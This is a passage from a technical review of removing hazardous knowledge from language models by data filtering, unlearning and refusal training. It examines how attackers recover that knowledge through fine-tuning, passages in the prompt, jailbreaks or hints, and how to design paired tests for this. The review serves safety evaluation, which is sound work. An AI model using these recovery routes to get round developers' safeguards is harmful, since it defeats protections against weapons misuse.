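> relative score = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

Filtering therefore removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, or 2.9 percentage points of accuracy. Out of 1,000 questions, the unfiltered model would get about 337 right and the filtered one about 308, compared with 250 for random guessing. Chen and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.4 points for each score. If these are standard errors, the reduction in the model's advantage could easily be anywhere from 28% to 39%.

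The relative figure is the better measure of what the filter did, because no filter can push a model's knowledge below zero. But it doesn't show how little knowledge there was to remove. Assuming each model guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered model about 8%. These were medium-sized models with little of the relevant knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about models that have a lot. Anyone who quotes the 33% should also give the two raw scores.

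Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, coding, prose or natural science at this threshold, though the results for mathematics varied a good deal between thresholds. They left open how much of the lost capability an attacker could recover by fine-tuning or through the context.

### Filtering documents and filtering tokens

Dangerous facts can also appear in documents mostly about other subjects. In a harmless example from 2019, Radford and colleagues noticed that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English web pages, had learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in the English text. A filter that removes whole documents has to either leave such fragments in or discard a lot of useful text with them.

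Rathi and Radford therefore compared filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Models this small know too little about weapons for a filter to make a measurable difference, so they used medicine as a substitute for the dangerous topic and biology as a substitute for the closely related knowledge that a developer would want to keep.

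To find the medical tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal representations into features that people can often name. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated features related to medicine, then trained a small classifier to assign the same labels with less compute. They used the labels in two ways, loss masking and token removal. In loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In token removal, a blank placeholder replaces them, so the model neither receives them as input nor is trained to predict them.

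They express the effect as a compute slowdown, which is the computing power used to train the filtered model divided by the computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

The larger number seems to depend on extending the trend beyond the models that were trained. Under the training recipe used, computing power grows roughly with the square of a model's size, so the smallest model took about a nine-hundredth of the computing power of the largest, and a seven-thousandth is well below that. The number also doesn't measure how much work an attack takes. As mentioned earlier, the attack took only 13 times as much text as undoing RMU.

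Other tests support the main finding. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The token-filtered models also wrote free-form answers to health questions, and a language model acting as judge marked these correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's answers. One model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". The filtered models kept their knowledge of subjects far from medicine, although token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology.

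Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models, but the largest model tested was tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few that a search tool puts in its context.

Token filtering combines reasonably well with refusal training. After the same refusal training, the models trained with medical tokens removed declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more of the other requests. Rathi and Radford think the models learned to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. If so, their refusals can't be very selective, which fits the trouble they had telling neurology from infectious disease. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

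Data filtering can support the no-trace claim for whatever the filter caught. It can also support a failure claim about bare questions, and that claim holds up better under fine-tuning than one based on unlearning. Filtering gives little support to a failure claim about contexts that contain the missing text, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they put the abstracts back into the prompt.

### How broad the filter has to be

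Some companies already filter training data. *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered its open-weight model's training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing filters from GPT-4o. Anthropic decided not to rely on filtering for chemical and biological weapons, and Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse there, explained why on X in 2026.

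Wei granted that jailbreaks and theft can't expose knowledge a model lacks. But when Anthropic filtered out only information directly about these weapons, the model's abilities changed fairly little. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research might have improved the results, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models look up more information themselves. Anthropic preferred classifiers, which it can update when somebody finds a new jailbreak.

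Kyle O'Brien, a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but wanted more evidence before drawing conclusions. He asked how much dangerous knowledge was lost compared with related harmless knowledge, and whether Anthropic had used a simple list of banned words or a multi-stage filter. He also asked whether the tests resembled textbook questions or realistic tasks, and whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He said that in his own work, replacing the removed documents with extra general biology text had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. He agreed that it would be hard to make naive filtering precise.

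Anthropic's published experiment fits both accounts. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, had earlier described its results as similar to his own, and both studies found that filtering reduces hazardous knowledge with little effect on other knowledge. But the 2.9-point fall in Anthropic's experiment is fairly small, as Wei said. O'Brien's study started much further above chance, and its fall from 53% to 40% is a reduction of about 46% on the same relative measure.

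The two men also have different claims in mind. Wei wants assurance that a model won't help someone build a weapon even when it can search the web, which is a no-help claim covering a broad range of contexts. O'Brien is mainly concerned with open-weight models, and he thinks keeping knowledge out of their weights is one of the few protections left. A filter could be worth having for O'Brien's purpose but still be insufficient for Wei's.

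Another participant in the debate thought that filtering might be redundant even if it worked perfectly. A model with web search could still find the missing knowledge, so the developer would have to train it not to look, or monitor what it does. If the developer can do either reliably, filtering adds nothing. This is a good argument about closed models with reliable monitoring, but monitoring is rarely that reliable. Rathi and Radford reply that filtering would make monitoring easier, because a model that lacks the knowledge would have to reason at length about the forbidden topic, which gives the monitor more to notice. The redundancy argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, since the developer can't monitor them.

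Someone else in the same discussion stated that Anthropic had applied some CBRN filtering to Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep it below the company's threshold for stricter protections. A model reaches that threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain CBRN weapons. Anthropic's documents neither confirm nor rule out this filtering. The system card mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including removing duplicates and "classification", without naming the topics. It reports mixed performance on dangerous knowledge about biological weapons, which a partial filter might produce, but so might many other things.

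Anthropic didn't offer its data filtering, whatever it covered, as a reason to consider Opus 4 safe. The company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the measures the company relied on against misuse, including classifiers, monitoring after the fact, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and exemptions for vetted users, but it doesn't include data filtering. Anthropic still describes its filtering in the same general words for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more recent model. Readers shouldn't take such wording in a model's documentation as a removal claim.

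Each filter produces only one model, so a developer who wants a version without virology for the public and another with virology for vaccine researchers has to do two training runs or train the public version further. O'Brien suggested further training, since a filtered model can learn the missing subject later. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes another option, GRAM, which Anthropic developed with the research company AE Studio. When the model trains on virology texts, only a separate compartment learns from them, and the general weights stay frozen. The developer can then delete the compartment or leave it in. With four compartments, one training run gives 16 possible versions.

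In tests on models with up to 5 billion weights, deleting a compartment worked about as well as filtering, including at resisting fine-tuning. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did practical tasks. Anthropic hasn't used the method in any released model, and warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

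### Working out what the filter removed

Several participants in the debate over Wei's account raised the possibility that a model might infer dangerous knowledge from permitted knowledge, without a prompt that supplies it. One pointed out that people discovered today's dangerous technologies by reasoning and experiment, so a sufficiently intelligent model could in principle rediscover them. On this view, a filter can't remove all the dangerous knowledge and keep all the harmless knowledge, because much of the dangerous knowledge follows from the harmless.

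This goes further than the tiger example, where the user had to tell the model what a tiger is. Here the model has to work out the forbidden idea by itself, and there is no closed-book question to show that it has done so.

How easily a model can work out knowledge missing from its training data probably depends on the subject. Much of computer security follows from how programs work, so a model that reads code well may find a weakness that no training document described. Many facts of biology, however, are accidents of evolution that somebody had to measure. General chemistry may narrow down which metal an enzyme needs, but it often won't identify it. The person who argued that models could rediscover dangerous technologies conceded that doing so may be disproportionately hard when the whole pattern is missing from the training data.

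The length of the task matters too. Suppose a procedure depends on 20 facts that the filter removed, and the model infers each correctly 80% of the time. If its errors are independent and none are caught along the way, it gets all 20 right about 1% of the time. At 95% per fact, it does so about 36% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same filter could be adequate for one model and inadequate for a somewhat better one. Feedback would also help, because an attacker who can test each step doesn't need the model to be right the first time.

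When one participant suggested that better models might fill in the gaps, another objected that there was no evidence of this. The published experiments can't settle the question because their models were far too small for the kind of reasoning at issue. Rathi and Radford used models with at most 1.8 billion weights, and O'Brien and colleagues used models with about 7 billion. Developers most want to say "cannot" about their strongest models, but they shouldn't assume that results from small models apply to large ones until somebody filters the training data of a strong reasoning model and tests it.

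| Method | What happens to the weights | When the context supplies the knowledge | When someone fine-tunes the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model becomes less willing to answer, but the knowledge stays | The model may still refuse, unless a jailbreak gets past the refusal | The refusals can disappear, and the knowledge is available again |
| Unlearning | The knowledge becomes harder to reach, and much of it usually stays | It depends on the method: some models can use the text, while others have lost part of the ability to read it | The knowledge often returns quickly, sometimes even after training on unrelated text |
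| Data filtering | The model never learns what the filter caught, but may learn from what it missed or infer the rest | The model can usually read the text and use it | The model has to learn the material, which took 1.5 to 13 times as much text as undoing RMU |

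## Testing with the removed knowledge back in the prompt

A closed-book test shows only whether a model can answer from its weights. A tester can ask the same questions with and without a passage that contains the missing knowledge, then compare the scores to see whether the model has lost only facts, which a user can paste back in, or also the ability to use them.

In 2024, Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested a model that another team had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. In-context relearning was one of the tests in their paper, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Later studies have used the approach on filtered and unlearned models, with results that seem to conflict.

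### Designing a paired test

The tester needs a baseline model that differs from the model under test only in the removal. Without one, a low score may only mean that the questions are hard. For unlearning or refusal training, the baseline can be the model from before the treatment. For filtering, someone has to train a second model from scratch on unfiltered text, with the same design and the same number of tokens. This is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues had a $476,000 computing contract for their pretraining runs.

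Both models should get the same questions, with the same wording, option order and scoring rule. The tester then varies the context given with each question.

| What the prompt contains | What the score shows |
|---|---|
| The question alone | What the model knows from its weights |
| The question and an irrelevant passage of the same length | Whether a longer prompt changes the score by itself |
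| The question and a passage with the missing knowledge | Whether the model can use the knowledge |
| A question on a harmless topic, with and without its passage | Whether the removal damaged reading in general |

The irrelevant passage should come from the same field as the relevant one, because specialist vocabulary alone may help a model guess. Some evidence for this comes from training. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology documents to the training data of a filtered model, expecting its scores to fall further, but the scores rose on several tests. They suspect that the false documents made the model familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the answer options. A passage in the prompt might raise scores in a similar way, and the tester would mistake the gain for successful reading.

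The harmless topic could be astronomy or cookery. A model that fails with a biology passage but does well with an astronomy passage has a problem specific to biology. If it fails with both, the removal has probably damaged its reading in general, and its failure in biology shouldn't count for much as a success of the removal.

With little extra work, the tester can add a condition in which the passage gives a different answer, for instance by changing zinc to iron in the abstract about the enzyme. A model that uses the passage should change its answer, while one that relies on its weights may not. This check matters most for the baseline, which may be able to answer many of the questions without the passage.

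Testers should also count refusals separately from wrong answers. A model that refuses may still be able to answer from the passage, and a jailbreak could draw that answer out.

### How much of the loss the context restores

The scores from a paired test can be combined into a single figure, the share of the lost performance that the context restores. Let B₀ be the baseline's score with an irrelevant passage, M₀ the modified model's score with an irrelevant passage, and M₁ the modified model's score with the relevant one. Then

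> share restored = (M₁ − M₀) / (B₀ − M₀).

The denominator is the number of points the model lost through the removal, and the numerator is the number it regained with the passage in the prompt. A share of 0 means the passage made no difference, and a share of 1 means it raised the modified model's score to the baseline's score without the passage. The share needs no correction for guessing, because subtracting 25 points from every score would leave both differences unchanged.

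The share can exceed 1, since a passage may contain answers that even the baseline didn't know. It therefore helps to work out a second figure, which uses the baseline's own score with the relevant passage, B₁:

> remaining gap = (B₁ − M₁) / (B₀ − M₀).

This test compares the two models when both have the passage in the prompt. If the remaining gap between them is close to 0, the removal makes almost no difference to a user who can supply the text.

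The following scores are invented. They describe a baseline and two modified models that look identical in a closed-book test.

| Invented scores | Baseline | Filtered model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| With an irrelevant passage | 68% | 32% | 32% |
| With the relevant passage | 92% | 86% | 50% |
| Harmless topic, with its passage | 94% | 93% | 91% |

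For the filtered model, the share restored is (86 − 32) / (68 − 32) = 54 / 36 = 1.5, so the passage more than makes up for the removal. The remaining gap is (92 − 86) / 36, or about 0.17. For the unlearned model, the share is (50 − 32) / 36 = 0.5, and the remaining gap is (92 − 50) / 36, or about 1.17. Its gap to the baseline is slightly larger with the passage than without it, because the baseline gains more from the text. The unlearned model's score of 91% on the harmless topic indicates that it can still read. If that score had been 55%, the same share of 0.5 would have been a sign of general damage.

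Both figures become unreliable when the removal lowers the model's score only slightly. On the harder WMDP biology questions, the unfiltered model in O'Brien and colleagues' study scored 43% and the most heavily filtered one 35%, a loss of 8 points. With 868 questions, the true loss could be anywhere from about 3 to 13 points because of chance alone. If a passage then raised the filtered model's score by exactly 6 points, the share of the loss restored could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8. Comparing the models question by question would narrow the range, since both answer the same questions, but a developer should still report the raw scores alongside the share.

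Measuring recovery only on the questions that the modified model got wrong exaggerates the passage's effect. A model that guesses wrong among four options will be right a quarter of the time if it guesses again, so some of the apparent recovery would happen without the passage.

The share restored is also an average over many passages, so it can't establish a failure claim, which depends on the model's best score in any allowed context.

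### Filtering without losing general knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues began with the 24,453 biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected as WMDP's forget set, including the source papers for the benchmark's questions. They ran a language model over about 15,000 of them to list specialist terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. Further checks left 6,178 terms.

The full filter has two stages. In the first, software searches each training document for the listed terms. About 92% of the web documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking and went straight into the training data. In the second, a small classifier checks the remaining documents and discards those it scores as too close to the forget set. Building and running the filter took less than 1% of the computing power used to train a model.

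In a test that included ordinary web text, the word list flagged 98% of the relevant documents. But fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant, and the classifier was meant to put the harmless ones back.

The models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens with a higher proportion of scientific papers and worked questions. The "strong" filter used the word list alone and removed every document it flagged, between 8% and 9% of the total. The "weak" filter did the same for the web text but added the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, which reduced the share of documents removed there from about 9% to 5%. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models saw some documents more than once.

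Filtering reduced general knowledge only slightly. On MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weakly filtered one 44.8% and the strongly filtered one 43.2%. LAMBADA is a rough check on reading in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, a word people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. The unfiltered and strongly filtered models both scored 47%, and the weakly filtered one scored 54%.

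The size of the filtered models' drop on the hazardous topic depends on the question format. The researchers ran a version of WMDP in which the model never sees the four options together. Software calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusts for length and picks the most probable. In this version the unfiltered model scored 36%, and the filtered models scored 24% and 27%, about what guessing would score. When the models could see the options, the filtered ones still scored 34% to 35% on the harder questions. Anyone who reports that filtering reduced a model to chance should therefore specify the format.

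O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models did badly only because the filter had removed examples of multiple-choice questions. They gave the unfiltered model and one filtered model extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions that they had screened with their word list. Both models gained about 2 points, so the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points. This is good evidence that the filtered model lacked knowledge rather than practice with the question format.

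### Resistance to fine-tuning

The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after fine-tuning on biology papers. The researchers used the forget set itself and went through all the papers twice. This took about 300 million tokens and 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights after a batch of text. Some runs changed all the weights, and others trained a small add-on.

Models trained with circuit breaking, which scrambles internal processing on a chosen topic, did much worse under fine-tuning. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a small amount of it brought the models' scores back to the unfiltered level. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which teaches nothing about the removed topic, undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

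These results favour filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not a lot. Someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can very likely run thousands. The researchers think good training text would be harder to obtain than computing power, though they had no data on how much text a real attacker would need.

### What happened when the models could read the abstract

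For the open-book test, the researchers took 1,000 abstracts from the forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that experts could answer without the abstract and that non-experts would find hard without it but trivial with it. They also told Claude which letter the correct answer should have and not to make that answer the longest, which removes one of the clues that make WMDP easy to guess.

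The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the small remaining difference may exist because a model does best when it can combine what it reads with what it already knows.

Circuit breaking had the opposite strengths and weaknesses from filtering, which kept the facts out of the weights. Circuit breaking interfered with the models' use of facts in the prompt, so filtered models that also had it often failed to answer correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. This held for ordinary circuit breaking and for a version with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations during training to make the safeguard harder to get around.

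Combining filtering with circuit breaking still failed against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. None of the models resisted this attack, whatever defences they had. This is unsurprising given the separate results, because fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, which was the only obstacle to reading the abstract, and filtering never prevented reading. The attacker therefore only needs to restore the model's ability to read about the field instead of teaching it the whole field.

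The study therefore doesn't support the claim that an open-weight model will fail when its context includes a paper stating the answer. Filtering combined with circuit breaking might support that claim for a closed model that outsiders can't fine-tune, at least for questions of this kind. The researchers had not trained their models to follow instructions or refuse requests, so the results reflect the models' ability to answer and provide little evidence about their willingness.

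### What an easy open-book question can measure

A question that becomes trivial once someone has read the abstract tests reading. The model has to find a sentence and pick which of four options matches it. To carry out a task, it might have to decide which papers matter, reconcile papers that disagree, notice that a step is missing and correct its own mistakes. Knowledge in the weights may help a good deal with all of these, but the test doesn't measure any of them.

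The near-baseline scores therefore show that missing facts no longer hold the filtered models back on questions about single facts. A filtered model given many papers might still be unable to do everything the unfiltered model can. A failure would have been more informative, since a model that can't pick out a stated fact is unlikely to manage anything harder.

It is also unclear how easy the questions were. O'Brien and colleagues describe them as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, but their instructions asked Claude for challenging, PhD-level questions that need deep understanding and solid background knowledge. These descriptions can't both be fully accurate. The filtered models' high scores suggest that most of the questions were closer to trivial, and the harder ones may explain why those models scored slightly below the unfiltered model. Giving the questions and abstracts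 to a few people with no training in biology would help settle this.

Claude also wrote each question from the abstract that the model later read. The correct option may share unusual words with the abstract, which would let a model find it by matching words without following the argument. Rewording the abstracts or asking for free-form answers would guard against this.

The models were also fairly weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, and it finished at 53%. Other open-weight models of roughly similar size score between 61% and 72%. A stronger model would probably understand the text in its prompt better, which would make the removed knowledge easier to resupply, but it would also have more knowledge for a filter to remove.

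### Unlearned models that can't use the passage

Results on unlearned models look quite different. Peng and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about fictitious authors, whom a model can know about only from being fine-tuned on the benchmark. The researchers made two such models unlearn 5% of the material, then asked about that 5% with and without a passage. The passage was the correct answer, word for word, so this was an even easier reading test than the one with the abstracts.

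A language model marked each answer right or wrong, and it agreed with a human marker on 97.5% of a sample of 120 answers. The table gives the proportion marked right for three of the six methods tested. NPO and RMU were described earlier. UNDIAL trains the model towards an altered version of its own predictions in which the answers to be forgotten are less likely. The last column gives the results after a repair the researchers designed.

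| Method and model | Question alone | With the passage | With the passage, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, Gemma-2B | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| NPO, Qwen3-8B | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| RMU, Gemma-2B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| RMU, Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| UNDIAL, Gemma-2B | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| UNDIAL, Qwen3-8B | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Putting the passage in the prompt restored most of the lost performance after NPO and UNDIAL, but almost none after RMU. Results were similar on a second benchmark, made of invented sales contracts between companies, where NPO scored 0.65 and 0.75, RMU scored 0.25 and 0.00, and UNDIAL scored 0.95 and 0.90.

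Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method penalises. RMU trains the model to turn text about the forgotten authors into noise, and the model still does this when a user pastes that text into the prompt. NPO lowers the probability of the correct answer to a question, and some of that reduction carries over to prompts that contain the answer. UNDIAL trains the model to predict something else, which puts less pressure on it to suppress the original text. But UNDIAL also removes less of the knowledge. Even without a passage in the prompt, models trained with UNDIAL answered more than a third of the questions correctly, which is more than a model retrained without the material would.

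The repair adds a third term to the training loss:

> total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss + μ × context loss.

The context loss compares the model's predictions with those of the original model when both have the question and the passage. It uses a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(x) is the probability that the unlearned model gives to a possible next token x, and p₀(x) is the probability that the original model gives to it, the divergence is

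> the sum over all x of p(x) × log(p(x) / p₀(x)).

The new term is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The model therefore learns to answer as the original would when the passage is in the prompt, while the forget loss still discourages it from answering from memory. μ sets the weight of the new term, and the results were not very sensitive to it.

After the repair, every score on the author questions was at least 0.95 with the passage in the prompt. Scores without the passage mostly stayed low, although NPO's rose by 0.06 on both models, the largest increase the researchers allowed when choosing their settings. On the sales contracts, five of the six scores with the passage reached 1.00, and the sixth, for RMU, rose from 0.00 to 0.80. In a single worked example, the repaired RMU model could also use a reworded passage and one that gave an author's three names separately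 for the model to combine. Longer or contradictory passages lowered the scores, but the repaired models still did better than the unrepaired ones.

The repair helps in judging a removal claim because it shows that a model can forget facts and still use a passage that contains them. The repaired RMU models answered almost none of the author questions correctly from memory, but almost all of them with the passage in the prompt. Failure to use a passage is therefore a side effect of some unlearning methods.

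The side effect is a defect for a customer who pastes in records that the company has deleted, but a developer worried about weapons might be pleased with RMU's score of 0.00. But that developer can't assume the result carries over from fictitious authors to virology, where the forbidden text shares much of its vocabulary with text the model has to keep. An attacker would also be able to tell from RMU's strings of meaningless syllables that something had interfered with the model.

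### When examples fail and fine-tuning succeeds

Xu and colleagues ran gradient ascent 100 times in succession, each time on a new batch of material to forget, and accuracy on that material fell from 78.9% to zero. Prompts couldn't restore the collapsed model, which looks like even stronger resistance to resupply. The table shows the results of their attempts to recover the lost accuracy.

| Attempt at recovery | Accuracy on the forgotten material |
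|---|---|
| None | 0.00% |
| Five examples from the forget set in the prompt | 0.01% |
| Reworded prompts | 0.03% |
| A jailbreak | 0.03% |
| Storing the weights with less precision | 0.00% |
| Fine-tuning on the forget set | 78.21% |

Measurements of the model's internal representations are consistent with these scores. Their average distance from the original model's representations was 31.7 after unlearning, 30.8 with the five examples in the prompt, and 1.0 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a tenth as much text as the model had unlearned brought accuracy back to 67%, provided the text came from the forget set.

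The five examples came from the forget set, but the researchers didn't choose them to contain what the model needed for the text it then had to predict. They were more a reminder of the subject than a source of answers.

The model was also too damaged to use any passage it was given, because the collapse had affected the knowledge it was supposed to keep as well. In a similar run with slightly smaller adjustments to the weights, accuracy on the material to be kept fell from 65.5% to 6.2%. Testing with passages on a harmless topic would probably have revealed the problem, because a model in that condition should fail with those too. The experiment shows that prompts can't repair a broken model, but not whether a working model that has lost some facts can use them when a prompt supplies them.

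### Teaching an unlearned model through dialogue

In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) removed knowledge for a different reason, to create an artificial pupil for students to teach. A capable model told to play a beginner tends to slip back into expert answers, so they made a model with about 7 billion weights unlearn parts of the Python programming language.

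The experiment used 2,074 multiple-choice questions and varied how many the model had to unlearn. The original model answered about 85% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy fell to about 75% after the model had unlearned 10% of the questions on the chosen concepts, and to below 50% when it had unlearned 40% or more. The test questions were different from the unlearned ones, so the model had lost some understanding of the concepts as well as the particular answers.

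A second language model then acted as a coach. When the pupil answered a question wrong, the coach explained the mistake and the pupil tried again. In one exchange, the pupil first treated a Python instruction for linking two error messages as a security feature for hiding one of them. After the explanation, it chose the right answer and gave the right reason. Across the test questions, coaching recovered part of what the pupil had lost, but the recovery was less complete when the pupil had unlearned more.

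Between attempts, Song and colleagues fine-tuned the pupil on the dialogue, which put the coach's explanations into its weights. The result therefore belongs with the other evidence that unlearned models relearn quickly when trained, even though it looks like resupply through conversation. To test resupply, the researchers would have to leave the weights unchanged, keep the coach's explanation in the prompt and ask a new question on the same concept, because a pupil that retries the same question may only have learned which option to avoid.

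### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once the experiments are compared by what the researchers supplied and whether they changed the weights.

| Study and removal method | What the researchers supplied | Did the weights change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering | An abstract containing the answer | No | Close to the unfiltered model |
| Peng and colleagues, NPO and UNDIAL | The answer itself | No | 0.81 to 0.97 |
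| Peng and colleagues, RMU | The answer itself | No | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| Xu and colleagues, repeated gradient ascent | Five examples from the forget set | No | 0.01% |
| Song and colleagues, unlearning of Python concepts | A coach's explanations, used for fine-tuning | Yes | Partial recovery |

In three of these rows, a working or selectively damaged model had the answer in its prompt. The rows differ mainly in how the removal affected the model's ability to read that prompt. Filtering removes documents before training, so it doesn't train the model to respond differently when the topic appears later. Unlearning trains the model to respond badly to particular text, and the more a method disrupts the model's processing of that text, the less the model can use it in a prompt.

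How the knowledge was removed may also matter. A filtered model lacks the fact. Song and colleagues unlearned their Python questions by training the model towards plausible wrong answers, so it may have learned wrong answers that a passage would need to override. These experiments don't show how much harder that is, because they used different models, subjects and questions. A fair comparison would filter one copy of a model, unlearn the same material from another, and give both copies the same passages.

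A low open-book score supports a removal claim only if the model still understands text on harmless topics well, since otherwise the score may reflect general damage. If the developer plans to release the weights, the score also has to stay low after fine-tuning. The circuit-broken models in O'Brien and colleagues' study kept most of their general abilities and resisted the abstracts in their prompts, but they lost that resistance once the researchers fine-tuned them.

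## Measuring how much the context has to supply

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the model a text that stated the answer. This tests whether the model can read, but a much smaller hint might have been enough. Suppose two models both fail the enzyme question and both answer it correctly after reading the abstract. One of them would also have answered correctly if the user had told it to think again about what the enzyme does. That model still had the fact in its weights, so a claim that the removal erased the fact is false for it. If the other model answers correctly only when given the abstract, it probably got the fact from there.

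### From a hint to open search

A tester can tell reminding from teaching by starting with almost no help and adding more until the model succeeds.

| Help given | What the prompt adds | What success suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | Emphasis or rewording, with no new facts | The fact was still in the weights |
| A few examples | Solved questions about other facts | The model needed the format or a reminder of the subject, or it inferred a pattern |
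| Passage | A text that states the fact | The model can read about the topic |
| Textbook | The whole subject, including much that is irrelevant | The model can find and combine what it needs |
| Open search | Whatever the model looks up | The model can also work out what to look for |

Testers should report the least help the model needed to answer correctly. If a hint containing no facts was enough, that is strong evidence that the knowledge survived, because such a hint can't tell the model, for example, which metal an enzyme needs. If the model still fails with a hint, that is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, since the tester may have tried the wrong hint.

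It is also hard to write a hint that contains no facts. "Think carefully about the metal" adds nothing to the question, but "it isn't iron" rules out an answer. One check is to give the same hint to a model that never saw the material, such as one trained on filtered data. If that model also improves, the hint contained information.

Solved examples need the same check. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses simple mathematical models of learning to show how a single example can remove a lot of uncertainty about the rule behind the data. Three solved questions about related enzymes that all use zinc might teach the model to answer "zinc". Examples also show the model the answer format, which can quickly improve its score without adding any knowledge of the subject. A tester who only wants to teach the format can take the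 examples from an unrelated subject, such as astronomy.

### Recovery from emphasis alone

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tested a hint of this kind on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using six unlearning methods. They began by measuring how much each token in a question contributed to the answer:

> contribution of a token = log p(answer, given the full question) − log p(answer, given the question without that token).

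One test question asked what pay rise health workers in Scotland had accepted from April 2023. Before unlearning, the model relied on words such as "rise" and "Scotland" and correctly answered 6.5%. After unlearning a set of news articles, it relied on those words less and answered 7%. This pattern was common for the news questions. When the unlearned models still answered correctly, they relied on much the same words as before in about 70% of cases, compared with 35% when they answered wrongly.

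The researchers then added a short instruction to pay attention to the words that had mattered before unlearning. The instruction supplied no facts, and the weights stayed the same. On average across the six methods, it recovered about half of the lost answers on the news, 31% on the Harry Potter books and 54% on the WMDP biology questions. Randomly sampling several answers without the instruction recovered 34%, 15% and 31%, respectively.

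Luck could explain much of the 54% recovery on WMDP. Zhang and colleagues tried the instruction with different sets of words and apparently counted an answer as recovered if any of them worked. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 44% chance of being right at least once in two tries and a 58% chance in three. The results for RMU support this explanation. Emphasis recovered 63% of its lost answers on the multiple-choice questions but only 10% on the news and 14% on the books, where the models had to write the answer themselves.

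The news results are harder to explain by luck, since few models would produce 6.5% by chance. With NPO, emphasis recovered about 70% of the lost news answers, which is good evidence that much of the knowledge was still there. But the researchers chose the words using the original model, which knew the answers, so the choice itself may have given away a little information. An attacker without the original model would have to find the right words by trial and error.

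### Counting bits

Information theory gives a way to compare a hint with an abstract. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Naming one of four options therefore takes

> log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

A 250-word abstract has about 1,500 characters. English carries very roughly one bit per character, so the abstract contains about 1,500 bits, 750 times the 2 bits needed to pick the right answer from four options. An open-book test with such an abstract shows that the model can find those 2 bits in the text, but not whether a much smaller clue would have been enough.

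Two bits of information are enough to reveal the answer to a four-option question. A tester who knows the answers and picks whichever of four hints works can pass on up to that much through the choice alone, even if none of the hints contains a fact. With k hints, the limit is log₂ k bits. Testers should fix the hint before they see the results, or give a model that never saw the material the same number of tries.

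What matters in practice is how much of the information in a text a particular model can use. An encrypted abstract contains as much information as the readable version, but a model that can't decrypt it gains nothing from it. Yilun Xu and colleagues developed this idea of usable information in 2020, and Hewitt and colleagues extended it in 2021 to measure what a source adds to information already available. For a single question, a tester can calculate

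> bits gained = log₂ p(right answer, with the text) − log₂ p(right answer, without it).

The invented figures below show how this separates what the prompt supplies from what the weights do. Both models start with a 12% chance of writing "zinc".

| Invented figures | Question alone | With a hint | With the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 12% | 48% (2 bits gained) | 96% (3 bits gained) |
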